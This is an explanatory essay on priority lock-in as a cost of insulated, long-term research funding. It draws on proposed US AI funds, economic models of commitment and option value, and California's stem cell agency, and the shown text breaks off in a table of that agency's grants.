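# Priority lock-in as a cost of durable research funding

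## Durable research funding and why people want it

Durable research funding is money that a government or a private founder commits to research for many years through an instrument that a single budget vote cannot undo, usually a bond, an endowment or a long statutory term. Supporters want it because research takes longer than budgets last and because governments change. One objection is that a fund politicians cannot easily change may keep paying for what its founders wanted after better uses within its purpose have appeared. This problem, called priority lock-in, matters most in fields that move fast.

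AI safety is one of those fields, and governments began funding it only recently. It is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own failures or through misuse. It includes making systems do what their designers intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and keeping control of systems that their operators have reason to distrust.

### The usual way of paying for public research

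Most public research money comes from a legislature that votes on it each year. In the United States, funding a programme takes two steps. Congress first authorises the programme by passing a law that states what an agency may do and often how much Congress intends to spend. It then appropriates the money in a separate act, one year at a time. Authorisation alone provides no money, and Congress regularly appropriates less than it has authorised. If it has not passed the appropriations by 1 October, when the budget year starts, it usually passes a stopgap that holds agencies near last year's spending and generally bars them from starting anything new.

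Agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation then award much of their money through competitive grants. Scientists send in proposals, panels of other scientists score them, and the agency pays for the best until the money runs out. A standard NIH project grant runs for up to five years. Traditionally, though, the agency has committed one year's money at a time and made the later years depend on what Congress appropriates. A five-year experiment can therefore depend on five budget votes, and afterward the laboratory has to compete again.

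This arrangement lets elected representatives decide how to spend taxpayers' money and stop paying for things that do not work. Its weakness, from a researcher's point of view, is that a programme ends unless representatives act to renew it, so opponents can end it by blocking renewal, even if they lack the majority to abolish it.

### Four forms of durable funding

Durable funding reverses that default, so the money continues unless someone gathers the votes to stop it. No instrument can guarantee the funding, since a legislature can repeal its own laws and voters can amend a state constitution, but ending it takes much more effort.

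Voter-approved bonds are one way to make research funding durable. A state asks its voters for permission to borrow a fixed sum for a stated purpose, sells bonds to investors, and repays them out of general revenue over decades. California's voters did this for stem cell research in 2004, when they approved $3 billion for a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). The money is hard for a legislature to take back, but an agency that has spent it must ask voters for more or close.

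An endowment has no end date. The founder sets aside capital, invests it, and spends only the return, or a small percentage of the total each year. The Wellcome Trust, a London charity, funds health research this way. American states also have old public endowments, but few are for science. Fortune (2026) reported that Texas and New Mexico have had state investment funds for decades and have used them mainly for education.

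Legislatures can also write several years of spending into one law. American budget officials call this mandatory spending, because the money flows without a yearly vote. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments, has been funded this way since 2010. Much of its money comes from a fee on health insurance plans, and in 2019 Congress renewed the arrangement for ten years. A multi-year authorisation may look similar, but legislators still vote on the money each year, so it is not durable in this sense.

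A fourth method protects the funding agency instead of its budget. The UK law that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research, bars ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. Ministers still set its budget, so they could cut its funding severely without closing it.

### The case for insulation

Insulation means rules that keep elected officials from cutting, moving or directing a fund's money. Its advocates argue that a research team may need years to recruit people, build equipment and collect data before it has anything to publish, while a legislator who looks at it after twelve months sees only costs. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, made the point about public programmes for AI in his September 2025 policy roadmap, *AI for America*. He wrote that plans for AI were everywhere, but few dealt with how to pay for the ideas over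 the long term. He cited Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, as one that Congress had underfunded and that had too often failed the people it was for.

Advocates also argue that uncertainty drives people away even when the money eventually arrives, and there is good evidence for this. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt, Perlman and Cheng linked university payroll records to American tax and earnings data. They compared laboratories whose single main NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal with laboratories whose funding continued. Staff of the interrupted laboratories were 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. Because these laboratories did get their grants renewed, the loss came from the gap alone. However, the study concerns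 delays in a competitive system, and a durable fund that ran its own competitions badly could produce the same gaps.

The remaining argument is political. A new government can cancel unfinished work, largely wasting what the previous government spent on it. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated thousands of NIH and National Science Foundation grants, some in the middle of clinical trials. Congress had already appropriated that money, so a longer appropriation by itself would not have saved the grants. Protection has to bind the executive as well as the legislature, so advocates of insulation tend to ask for independent boards and limits on dismissal along with guaranteed money.

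One government AI safety body has already gone through a change of this sort. In late 2023, under President Biden, the US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. Congress had not established the institute by statute, so the department could change its name and mission. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with what he called regulation and censorship under the guise of national security. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess AI systems from rival countries, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

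The centre went on testing models and working with developers under voluntary agreements. The episode therefore supports a narrower claim than advocates sometimes make. A new administration redirected a safety body within five months, without a vote in Congress, but did not shut it down. Whether that counts as damage depends partly on one's view of the new brief, and people who voted for a change of policy could fairly say they got one.

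### Insulated funds for AI

In his roadmap, Kelly applied the case for insulation to AI. He proposed an AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund that leading AI companies would pay into. Its investments would be "mandatory spending not subject to the annual appropriations process", and its governing rules should keep it "insulated from short-term political or business pressures". Kelly did not describe the board or the rules that would protect the fund from interference.

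In his formal description of the fund, Kelly gave it two purposes, which are to prepare American workers for an economy that uses AI, with union-led apprenticeships as the model, and to invest in energy infrastructure, with affordable access to clean power and water. Research into the harms of AI comes up only later, in a chapter on public trust, where he wrote that the fund "can" provide resources for research and partnerships that advance responsible AI. The same chapter suggests that government agencies with support from the fund might test AI products for misuse before release. Jon Keegan, in *Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a fund*, listed research into harms such as fraud, bias and damage to mental health among the plan's ideas. That is a fair reading of the plan's spirit but firmer than its wording. Keegan also called the outline "light on specifics".

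The roadmap also left open where the money would come from. Kelly mentioned charges based on large-scale use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-driven advertising tools, or on windfall gains from AI. He also suggested redirecting money from federal programmes that had outlived their use. He called the list a starting point for conversation.

Senator Mark Kelly's account of the fund then shifted. At the Brookings Institution in March 2026, he described it chiefly as a pool of money from data centre companies that would pay for improvements to the electricity grid, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026). On 24 September 2026 he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, a bill that would create the fund in law. His announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes it as a dedicated trust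 fund for workers, jobseekers and communities.

Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) gives the most detail on the bill. Three new taxes would feed the fund: on digital advertising revenue, on the use of AI as measured by the data it generates, and on the excess profits of AI firms. Congress would start it off with $30 billion, which the fund would pay back to the Treasury over time. A council of AI experts, some of them from labour, higher education and workforce development, would oversee it. The money would go to:

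- grants for paid training that leads into jobs relying on human judgment, trust and physical presence
- support for entrepreneurs and small businesses
- unemployment benefits of at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks

The bill also has a general aim that includes "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". A sympathetic council might decide that this covers safety research. But none of the programmes Roll Call listed is for research, and the context suggests that the bill means harms to workers. The supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) mostly praised its help for workers. They included Gina Raimondo, who set up the AI Safety Institute as Biden's commerce secretary. Roll Call did not report whether the bill keeps the roadmap's exemption from annual appropriation,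 and trust funds are not automatically exempt.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had proposed a much larger fund three months earlier. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would levy a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. The companies would pay it in newly issued shares, enough to give the public half of each company, and the shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury. Sanders put the fund's value at about $7 trillion in his press release of 18 June 2026, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

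An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would pay its running costs out of the fund, so Congress could not put pressure on it by cutting its budget. Kelly's roadmap is much less specific about how to keep politicians at a distance.

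Congress, not the commission, would decide how to spend the proceeds. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less administrative costs, but Congress would still have to release the money through an appropriations act or another law. The money could go to direct payments to the American people and to a decent standard of living that includes health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. Congress would decide the split between these two broad uses. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, and it prohibits using the money to rescue a failing AI company.

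The fund's named uses do not include any research. The bill addresses safety through the commission's voting power, since members must promote five goals, including public safety, when they vote the fund's shares and choose company directors. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary that accompanied the bill, describes one of the commission's seven seats as reserved for expertise in AI safety. The bill's wording is looser and calls for experience in the development, deployment or governance of AI systems, which a product manager could have.

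The yearly sum is also less certain than the 5% figure implies. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. His main American precedent, the Alaska Permanent Fund, has lasted 50 years, but its yearly payment per resident fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings. A permanent endowment can still pay out unevenly, which makes it harder for a laboratory to cover salaries.

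Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both lacked co-sponsors when Kelly introduced his, and Roll Call judged Sanders's unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In mid-August, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026) showed no action on Sanders's bill since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced.

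## What priority lock-in is, and the argument that insulation causes it

A fund has priority lock-in when its rules or habits, rather than a considered choice, keep it paying for its founding priorities after better uses within its purpose have appeared. A fund's purpose is the problem it exists to solve, such as reducing the harm that AI systems cause. A priority is one way of working on that problem, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A cancer fund that ignores malaria has no lock-in, however much good its money might do there, because malaria lies outside its purpose. It would have lock-in if the law that created it named a class of drugs and it therefore kept paying for them after its own scientists thought them outdated.

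"Better" here means better for the fund's own purpose, judged by what people could know at the time. A line of research that looks wasteful only in hindsight does not count as lock-in.

### Four things that resemble lock-in

Diversion means spending a fund's money outside its purpose, as when a legislature short of cash uses research money to repair roads. It is close to the opposite of lock-in, since the money moves too easily, and preventing it is a main purpose of insulation. People confuse the two in political fights. A board that wants to keep its programme can call any reallocation diversion, and a government that wants the money can accuse the board of lock-in. Asking whether the new use serves the fund's purpose usually settles the matter, but the new brief that the US Commerce Department gave its AI testing centre in 2025 is a hard case. The focus on security risks was a change of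 priorities, while the duty to guard American companies against foreign rules was arguably a new purpose.

Bureaucratic inertia is the tendency of any organisation to keep doing what it did last year, and agencies on yearly budgets have it too. Inertia can produce lock-in, which is why the definition mentions habits as well as rules, but a fund can take eighteen months to process a grant and still choose its topics well. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, a defence of laws that bind later legislatures, Posner and Vermeule (2002) observed that early legislatures make choices that stick through "path dependence and inertia", even without a special rule to protect them. So when an insulated fund changes slowly, a similar fund without the insulation might not have changed any faster.

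Capture by grantees means that the people who receive the money gain control over where it goes. A captured fund often keeps its founding priorities, because the laboratories that won the first grants have the most influence. But grantees can also pull a fund away from those priorities and toward whatever they are good at. Conflict-of-interest rules and outside reviewers help against capture, but they do little against lock-in at a fund whose honest board has no legal power to pay for anything new.

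Deliberate persistence is the hardest to tell from lock-in, because in both cases outsiders see a fund keep the same priorities. Some research takes fifteen years, and a board may have good reason to keep paying for it. The best test is whether someone with the power to switch looked at the alternatives and gave a reason for staying, though that reason may be a rationalisation. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, described decisions about when to stop a losing project as clouded by what the organisation has already invested. The decision should depend on the return on future spending, which past spending can legitimately affect, since finishing a half-built dataset costs less than starting a new one.

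### Five levels at which a founder or board can fix a priority

| Level | How it can fix a priority | What it usually takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purposes | The founding law names a method along with the problem | A new law or another public vote |
| Eligibility and ranking rules | Only certain institutions may apply, or one line of work earns extra points | A board decision, unless the founding law sets the rules |
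| Spending schedules | One line of research gets a set share, or construction must come first | A board decision or a new law |
| Seats on the governing board | Particular professions, institutions or interest groups hold reserved seats | A change to the founding instrument |
| Buildings, staff and expertise already paid for | The laboratory suits one kind of experiment and the staff know one field | Time and money, even where no rule stands in the way |

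A fund can be open at one of these levels and closed at another. Suppose a fund has a very broad purpose, "research that makes AI systems safer," but accepts applications only from university departments and gives a third of the marks for publications in machine-learning journals. A company of security engineers with a promising way to contain an untrustworthy system would get nothing, even though nobody decided against funding its topic. Conversely, a law may name a single method while the scoring guide defines that method so loosely that staff can fund almost anything.

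A fund can also give a field a seat on its board without budgeting for research in that field. The summary of Senator Sanders's wealth fund bill, for example, gives AI safety expertise a board seat, but the list of uses leaves out research.

Founders probably think least about buildings and staff. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls spending on equipment "dedicated" when the equipment has one specific use and its owner cannot readily convert it. Fishing fleets are the usual example. A laboratory built for one type of experiment is similar. Its board may be legally free to choose any experiment and still find that every other one costs much more than the old one.

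### Two invented funds

Suppose a state sets up a Guaranteed Fund for research to reduce harm from AI systems and promises it $50 million a year for fifteen years. The board can move money between topics by a simple majority at any meeting. A neighbouring state sets up a Single-Method Fund for the same purpose, but the law allows it to spend money only on interpretability, and the legislature votes on its budget every year.

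Five years later, most researchers conclude that testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour would do more good than further work on interpretability. The Guaranteed Fund's board can start moving its money the following month. No rule prevents the change, so if the board doesn't make it, the cause is habit, staff, grantees or the board's own judgment. The Single-Method Fund's board cannot legally pay for the tests until the legislature amends the law, so that fund has lock-in even though its budget has no protection.

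A yearly budget vote gives legislators a regular chance to reconsider what the money is for, and they can let the fund lapse and spend the money elsewhere. But the vote does not end priority lock-in by itself. Legislators who vote on the money separately from the law that authorizes it, as Congress does, could renew the budget for years without reconsidering its purpose.

Durable funding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lock-in. Critics can still argue that insulation makes lock-in more likely or longer-lasting, and that is the claim worth testing.

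The Single-Method Fund also shows a problem with the definition. If its law had made interpretability the fund's whole purpose, no better use within that purpose could have appeared, and the fund would not have counted as locked in. A careful drafter could avoid the label by writing a narrow purpose into the law, so it makes sense to judge a fund's purpose by the reasons its founders gave the public as well as by the law's wording.

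### The argument in five premises

Critics of insulated funds rarely set the argument out in full. It needs these steps:

1. Insulation needs rules that are hard to change.
2. Those rules fix priorities as well as money.
3. The best priorities change within the fund's life.
4. The fund cannot follow them.
5. The resulting loss exceeds what insulation protects.

If all five hold, the insulation does more harm than good. Someone who accepts all but the final comparison can conclude only that lock-in is a real cost, which most supporters of durable funding would probably concede.

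### Does insulation need rules that are hard to change?

The best case for hard rules comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know exactly what their actions will do, so their argument does not depend on politicians being foolish or corrupt. Even so, a government that picks the best action at each moment can end up with a worse result than one that follows a rule, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

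Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building would have avoided the expense. Patents raise a similar problem, because once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government known for doing that would see fewer inventions.

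The mathematics is short. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in two successive periods, π₂ for the government's policy in the later period, and S for the good of society. A government that waits until the later period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given. It therefore leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The term measures how the expectation of π₂ had already changed people's behaviour and what that change was worth to society. Waiting is harmless only if the term is zero, which means either that expectations did not affect behaviour or that the change in behaviour made no difference to society.

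Research funding fits the pattern. A legislature can cut a laboratory's money after the laboratory has hired staff and bought equipment, and the cut may look sensible at the time. Scientists who expect such cuts will go into another field. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, and institutions that make changing them "a difficult and time-consuming process" except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

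That suggestion is also a good reply to the premise as critics use it, because a two-year delay gives laboratories time to adjust and still lets every legislature change its mind. Insulation needs rules that are slow to change, but they need not be nearly impossible to change.

American law also limits entrenchment, since one legislature may not bind its successors, and courts have long treated this rule as a constitutional principle. Posner and Vermeule argued that the principle has no good justification and that legislatures should be free to entrench laws. Other law professors disagreed, including Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), who replied directly in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. For now, founders who want more protection than an ordinary federal statute gives have to use a constitution, a ballot measure that legislators cannot freely amend, or a contract. In *United States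 v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with financial institutions. A binding multi-year contract could protect a laboratory without making the fund's own rules harder to change, although standard research grants are easier to terminate than such a contract.

A policy can also be entrenched more weakly by changing who decides. Members of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each expected to give in to voters at home when a local base came up for closure, so they handed the choice to a body outside Congress. A majority could still have repealed the arrangement, but doing so had become harder, and Posner and Vermeule called this a weak form of entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs (2015), who compared formal entrenchment through legal rules with functional entrenchment through other political means, also treated a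 switch of decision-maker as a way to entrench a policy. An independent research board likewise moves decisions to another body, and it doesn't need a fixed list of topics.

### Do the rules have to fix priorities as well as money?

Founders have a practical reason to fix funding and its purposes together. Voters and legislators rarely approve money without a purpose in mind, and a coalition that has used its influence to win funding for one kind of research will want a guarantee that the money goes there. California's voters, for example, approved the stem cell agency's funding and purposes in a single measure.

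The risk of evasion gives founders another reason to define a fund's purpose in detail. Posner and Vermeule imagined a law that bans bicycles from a park and that later legislators cannot openly repeal. Those legislators could declare that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles", or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Posner and Vermeule regarded such evasion as an ordinary problem of legal interpretation that courts and legislatures handle all the time, but it is still a real worry for anyone drafting a research fund. A hostile government could relabel routine software testing as "AI safety research" and spend the whole budget on it. A detailed definition prevents this, but it also fixes the meaning of safety research as of the year it was drafted.

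However, a law can protect a research budget without fixing the topics it funds. Posner and Vermeule divided an entrenching law into its content, P, and a rule, R, that sets the conditions for repealing it. R must also cover itself, or a later majority could repeal R first and then P. A drafter can apply R to the budget and let a majority of the board change the topics.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, give this reply some theoretical support. They studied a person who wants to save but knows she will be tempted to spend. She also expects to learn something later that nobody else can verify, such as how badly she needs the money that year. Removing all her choices would stop her from giving in to temptation, but it would also stop her from using what she learns. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition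 on how her needs vary, that minimum is the only rule she needs, and she can choose freely above it.

The same mathematics covers a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Here g is public spending, c is private consumption and θ is the value of public services that year, which only the government can observe. Citizens want to maximise θU(g) + W(c), where U and W measure the benefit of each kind of spending. The government wants to maximise θU(g)/β + W(c), where β is below 1, so it gives public services more weight than citizens do. The solution includes a cap on public spending, and under the same condition a cap alone is enough for citizens.

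In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original paper's propositions. They showed that the best rule may sometimes include "money burning", which makes the decision-maker throw resources away. This changes the ideal rule, but the trade-off between commitment and flexibility remains.

A legislature tempted to underspend on long-term research resembles a person tempted not to save. The natural remedy is a minimum total budget, with freedom over how to spend it. If founders want to protect a topic because they expect the board to be biased against it, for instance in favor of work that industry finds convenient, the same logic supports a minimum share for that topic. It gives much less support to a fund that can pay for nothing else. The comparison is loose, because the model covers a single choice between spending now and later, while a research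 board chooses among dozens of topics.

### Do the best priorities change within the fund's life?

The longer a research fund lasts, the more time there is for new methods to appear and old ones to stop producing results. The nineteenth-century jurist Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures would remove one subject after another from their successors' control. In defending entrenchment, Posner and Vermeule replied that changes in technology, society and politics keep producing new issues, so later legislatures will always have something left to decide. For a research fund, new issues are a problem because its founders may never have thought to include them.

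Economists have a way to put a price on being able to respond. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or wait. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or wild, but the answer will be clear by the next period. Writing B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in each period, 1 for developed land, 0 for wild land and θ for the unknown, the two choices are worth:

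- develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- wait, then choose: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

E means the average over possible outcomes. An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at B₁(0) plus the larger of the two averages for the next period. That figure is never higher than the true value of waiting and is often lower. The difference is the option value.

Here is the same calculation with invented numbers for a research fund. The fund can build a laboratory that suits only method A, or it can give general grants that can go to any method. In the first five years the laboratory produces 6 units of benefit and the grants produce 5. In the next five years method A will be worth either 10 or 2, with equal chances, and method B will be worth 5 for certain. The laboratory produces 6 + 6 = 12 units on average. If the fund learns nothing new before the second period, it will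 give the grants to A, which is still better on average, and they will produce 5 + 6 = 11 units, less than the laboratory. But if the fund finds out in time how A has turned out, it can support A when A is worth 10 and switch to B when A is worth 2. The grants then produce 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 units on average, more than the laboratory. The option value is 1.5 units, the difference between 12.5 and 11.

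Fisher stressed that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. In the model, if nobody learns which method is better before the fund closes, or if the founders' choice stays the best one, flexibility is worth nothing, so lock-in does no harm and the laboratory was the right choice.

The best objection in principle from defenders of durable funding is that the best priorities may not change often. Scientists follow fashions, and a fund that changed course with every fashion would lose out on work that takes a long time. Some needs, such as trained people, shared data and reliable ways of measuring results, also stay the same while techniques change. A fund that prioritized them might have little reason to change its priorities after fifteen years. How often the best priorities change is a factual question, and the answer will vary by field.

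### Is the fund unable to follow?

A fund's board can know that its priorities are out of date and still be unable to change them. If voters wrote the priorities into law, the board may need another public vote, which costs money and might fail. Founders also cannot plan for everything. Halac and Yared, who extended the work on commitment and flexibility to government budgets, noted that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every shock or contingency. The people who wrote a fund's rules a decade ago had even less chance of anticipating a scientific method that did not yet exist.

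But founders can plan for change without knowing what the change will be. Amador and colleagues pointed out that if an outsider could observe and verify the new information, a contract could depend on it. The person in their model would then save less in a year of proven need, but not because of temptation. A research fund could, for example, require its board to reconsider its topics if an outside panel reports that a method has failed.

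Scientific news is only partly verifiable, though. Anyone can check that a new technique exists, but whether it deserves half the budget is a matter of judgment. This is a reason to let people who know the field choose, and to limit them only where founders expect bias. Economists who study delegation work on the same problem of how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different.

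Boards also reinterpret their rules. A purpose that looks narrow on paper may allow a good deal more than it seems to once lawyers and scientists work with it. "Cannot follow" is therefore too strong for most funds. A more defensible premise is that the fund follows late, and the cost depends on how late.

### Is the loss larger than what insulation protects?

The last premise is a comparison that can easily go either way, as an invented example shows. One fund spends $100 million a year for ten years. Its priorities are right for the first four years, but after that each dollar does 30% less good than it would in the best alternative use. Over the remaining six years, lock-in costs the equivalent of $180 million. A second fund with the same total spending keeps up perfectly with its field but has yearly budgets, and it wastes a fixed share of its money on gaps, cancellations and staff departures.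 The two funds lose the same amount if that share is 18%, so the second is the better choice at 10% and the worse one at 20%.

Critics have a stronger case in fast-moving fields, where a fund's priorities go out of date sooner and the loss has more years to accumulate, while defenders have a stronger case where legislators are unreliable. In the model of Amador and colleagues, the minimum level of saving rises with the temptation to spend, and wider variation in the person's needs favours more flexibility. A legislature that often cuts research on impulse is therefore a reason for more commitment, even if it causes some lock-in.

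Defenders of durable funding can also use the option-value argument. In Fisher's model, only development is permanent, because land left wild can be developed later. Research funding decisions have permanent consequences either way. A specialised laboratory is hard to convert, and a research team that breaks up is hard to reassemble. The study of lapsed NIH grants suggests that even a short funding gap can make a laboratory lose some of its staff. Keeping a team together through a bad budget year therefore also keeps an option open. It might even be worth paying the team to do slightly outdated work if it could later turn to something better.

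Some critics also object on democratic grounds that insulation stops today's majority from spending its own taxes as it likes. In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) described entrenchment as giving people a stable law to rely on while frustrating democratic majorities. This objection is serious, but it is separate from lock-in because it would apply equally to an insulated fund with perfect priorities. Counting it as part of the harm of lock-in makes lock-in look worse than it is.

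Posner and Vermeule pointed out that ordinary laws already balance stability and flexibility, because they last until someone repeals them. That balance suits some policies better than others, so Congress gives some laws an expiry date when it wants more flexibility. Posner and Vermeule argued that it should also be able to entrench laws when it wants more stability. On this view, the rules of a fund for a fast-moving field should be easier to change than those of a fund for a study that tracks the same patients' health for thirty years, even if the same legislators create both funds.

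## California's stem cell agency: what its law fixed and where its money went

The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) was a strong candidate for priority lock-in, which makes it a good test of whether hard rules freeze a fund's priorities. Its founders protected its money in the state constitution, gave one line of research priority by law and set rules for who could sit on its board. Three years later, scientists found a way to make cells very similar to those used in that research, without the embryos that had made it controversial.

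### Why voters passed Proposition 71

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into more specialised cells. Those in adult tissue generally produce only the cell types of that tissue; for example, a blood stem cell makes blood cells. Embryonic stem cells, which scientists take from embryos three to five days old, can become almost any cell in the body, an ability called pluripotency. Since scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in a laboratory in 1998, doctors have hoped to use them to replace cells lost to type 1 diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. But taking the cells destroys the embryo, which many Americans consider wrong.

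Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013), a review that CIRM itself requested, traces the federal rules that followed from this disagreement. Since 1995, under the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, Congress has forbidden federal spending on research that creates or harms human embryos. In 2000 the Clinton administration issued guidelines that would have paid for work on embryonic cells, though not for deriving new ones, but it left office before making any grants. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money to cell lines that already existed on that date. (A line is a population of cells from one source that laboratories can keep growing and share.)

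Californians approved Proposition 71 on 2 November 2004, by 59% to 41%. Burgin's *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71* (2016) treated the vote as the state's response to Bush's limits. The campaign also promoted the measure as a route to cures. In *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine and Proposition 71*, the Center for Genetics and Society complained that the campaign relied on claims of near-term cures and on voters who wanted to register their opposition to Bush. The Center supports stem cell research but opposed this measure. It put the campaign's spending at $35 million, almost half of it from venture capitalists.

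These public reasons help distinguish the fund's purpose, finding treatments for serious diseases, from its founding priority, research on pluripotent cells that the federal government would not fund.

### What the drafters wrote into the law

Proposition 71 added an article to the state constitution. The article created CIRM, gave it money "without regard to fiscal year", and barred the legislature and the governor from moving the money to any other purpose. Removing that protection would take another statewide vote. The article also allows CIRM to pay for stem cell research, research buildings and "other vital research opportunities" that could lead to treatments.

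The constitutional article and the accompanying statute both define pluripotent stem cells as cells that can renew themselves and develop into multiple types of adult cell. The definition adds that they "may" come from embryos left over after fertility treatment or from somatic cell nuclear transfer, a form of cloning in which a scientist puts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The drafters left out reprogrammed adult cells because nobody had made any yet. A reader could take the two sources as a complete list or only as examples.

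The statute also required a working group of 15 scientists, seven patient advocates and the board's chair to review applications and advise the board. The group had to place "a high priority" on pluripotent and progenitor cell research that was unlikely to receive timely or sufficient federal funding. (Progenitor cells are partly specialised but can still divide.) CIRM could not fund other categories of research that the NIH funded.

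The one exception to this rule allowed the working group to recommend a proposal from outside the priority as a "vital research opportunity" if two-thirds of a quorum agreed that it was substantially superior. A quorum was 65% of the members eligible to vote, so ten of the 23 members could be enough.

The priority rule depended on what the federal government would fund, and it did not contain the word "embryonic". In 2004 the pluripotent research that Washington would not fund was mostly research on new embryonic lines, so the rule favoured that work. If federal policy changed, the rule would favour different research. The drafters also required CIRM to report annually on stem cell funding available from other sources and on promising new areas of research.

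Other clauses limited the pace of spending. The state could borrow $3 billion but sell no more than $350 million of bonds in a year. CIRM's research commitments also had yearly ceilings, which rose from 5.6% of the total in the first year to 11.3% in years four through nine, then fell to 7.5% in the tenth. Unused money carried over. Up to 10% of the bond money, after certain costs were deducted, was for laboratories that grantees intended to build in the first five years.

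The law set requirements for all 29 board seats. Five members come from named University of California campuses. The governor and three other state officials appoint 12 more from universities, research institutes and life science companies. Ten represent patients with particular diseases, including Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, heart disease and HIV. The last two are the chair and vice chair, who must have a documented history of successful stem cell advocacy.

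Starting in 2007, legislators could amend the statute, except for its bond provisions. Any amendment had to enhance CIRM's ability to carry out its purposes, and it needed the governor's signature and the votes of 70% of the members of each house (56 of 80 Assembly members and 28 of 40 senators). Xconomy's *California Stem Cell Agency Shifts Focus to Clinical Treatments* (2013) cited this threshold as the condition for changing CIRM's structure. The threshold was high, but the legislature met it in 2010, when it amended some of Proposition 71's provisions through Senate Bill 1064.

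### Where the money went

Opponents sued, and the lawsuits held up CIRM's operations for more than a year. In February 2007 the board approved its first grants for specific research projects, choosing 72 of 231 proposals for about $45 million. CIRM's *$45 Million Headed For Stem Cell Research In California* described the grants as focused solely on human embryonic stem cell research. A month later the board approved another $75.7 million for established scientists, according to California Stem Cell Report's *CIRM Press Release on the Latest Grants* (2007). Those grants also went to embryonic work, and a few projects in the two rounds involved cloning. The board's chair, Robert Klein, said that CIRM was concentrating its early efforts on embryonic research because of the federal restrictions, as California Healthline's *California Takes Lead in Stem Cell Research Funding* reported.

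The most detailed count of what followed comes from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American research group that opposes abortion and the use of embryos in research. In Charlotte Lozier Institute's *The Ethical Stems of Good Science*, Gene Tarne sorted CIRM's grants by the type of cell each project used. He mostly left out buildings and training, which can serve any type. His main figures are these:

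| Round | All grants | Projects using embryonic cells or cloning | Projects using neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research grants, February and March 2007 | 101 ($121 million) | 101 ($121 million) | 0 |
| New cell lines, June 2008 | 16 ($23 million) | 8 (about $11 million) | 8 ($11.7 million) |
| Tools and technologies, 2008 | 23 ($19 million) | 16 ($14 million) | 2 on adult cells only ($1.8 million) |
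| Early translational, April 2009 | 15 ($68 million) | 9 ($35 million) | 6 ($33 million) |
| Disease teams, October 2009 | 14 ($230 million) | 4 ($71.5 million) | 10 ($158 million) |
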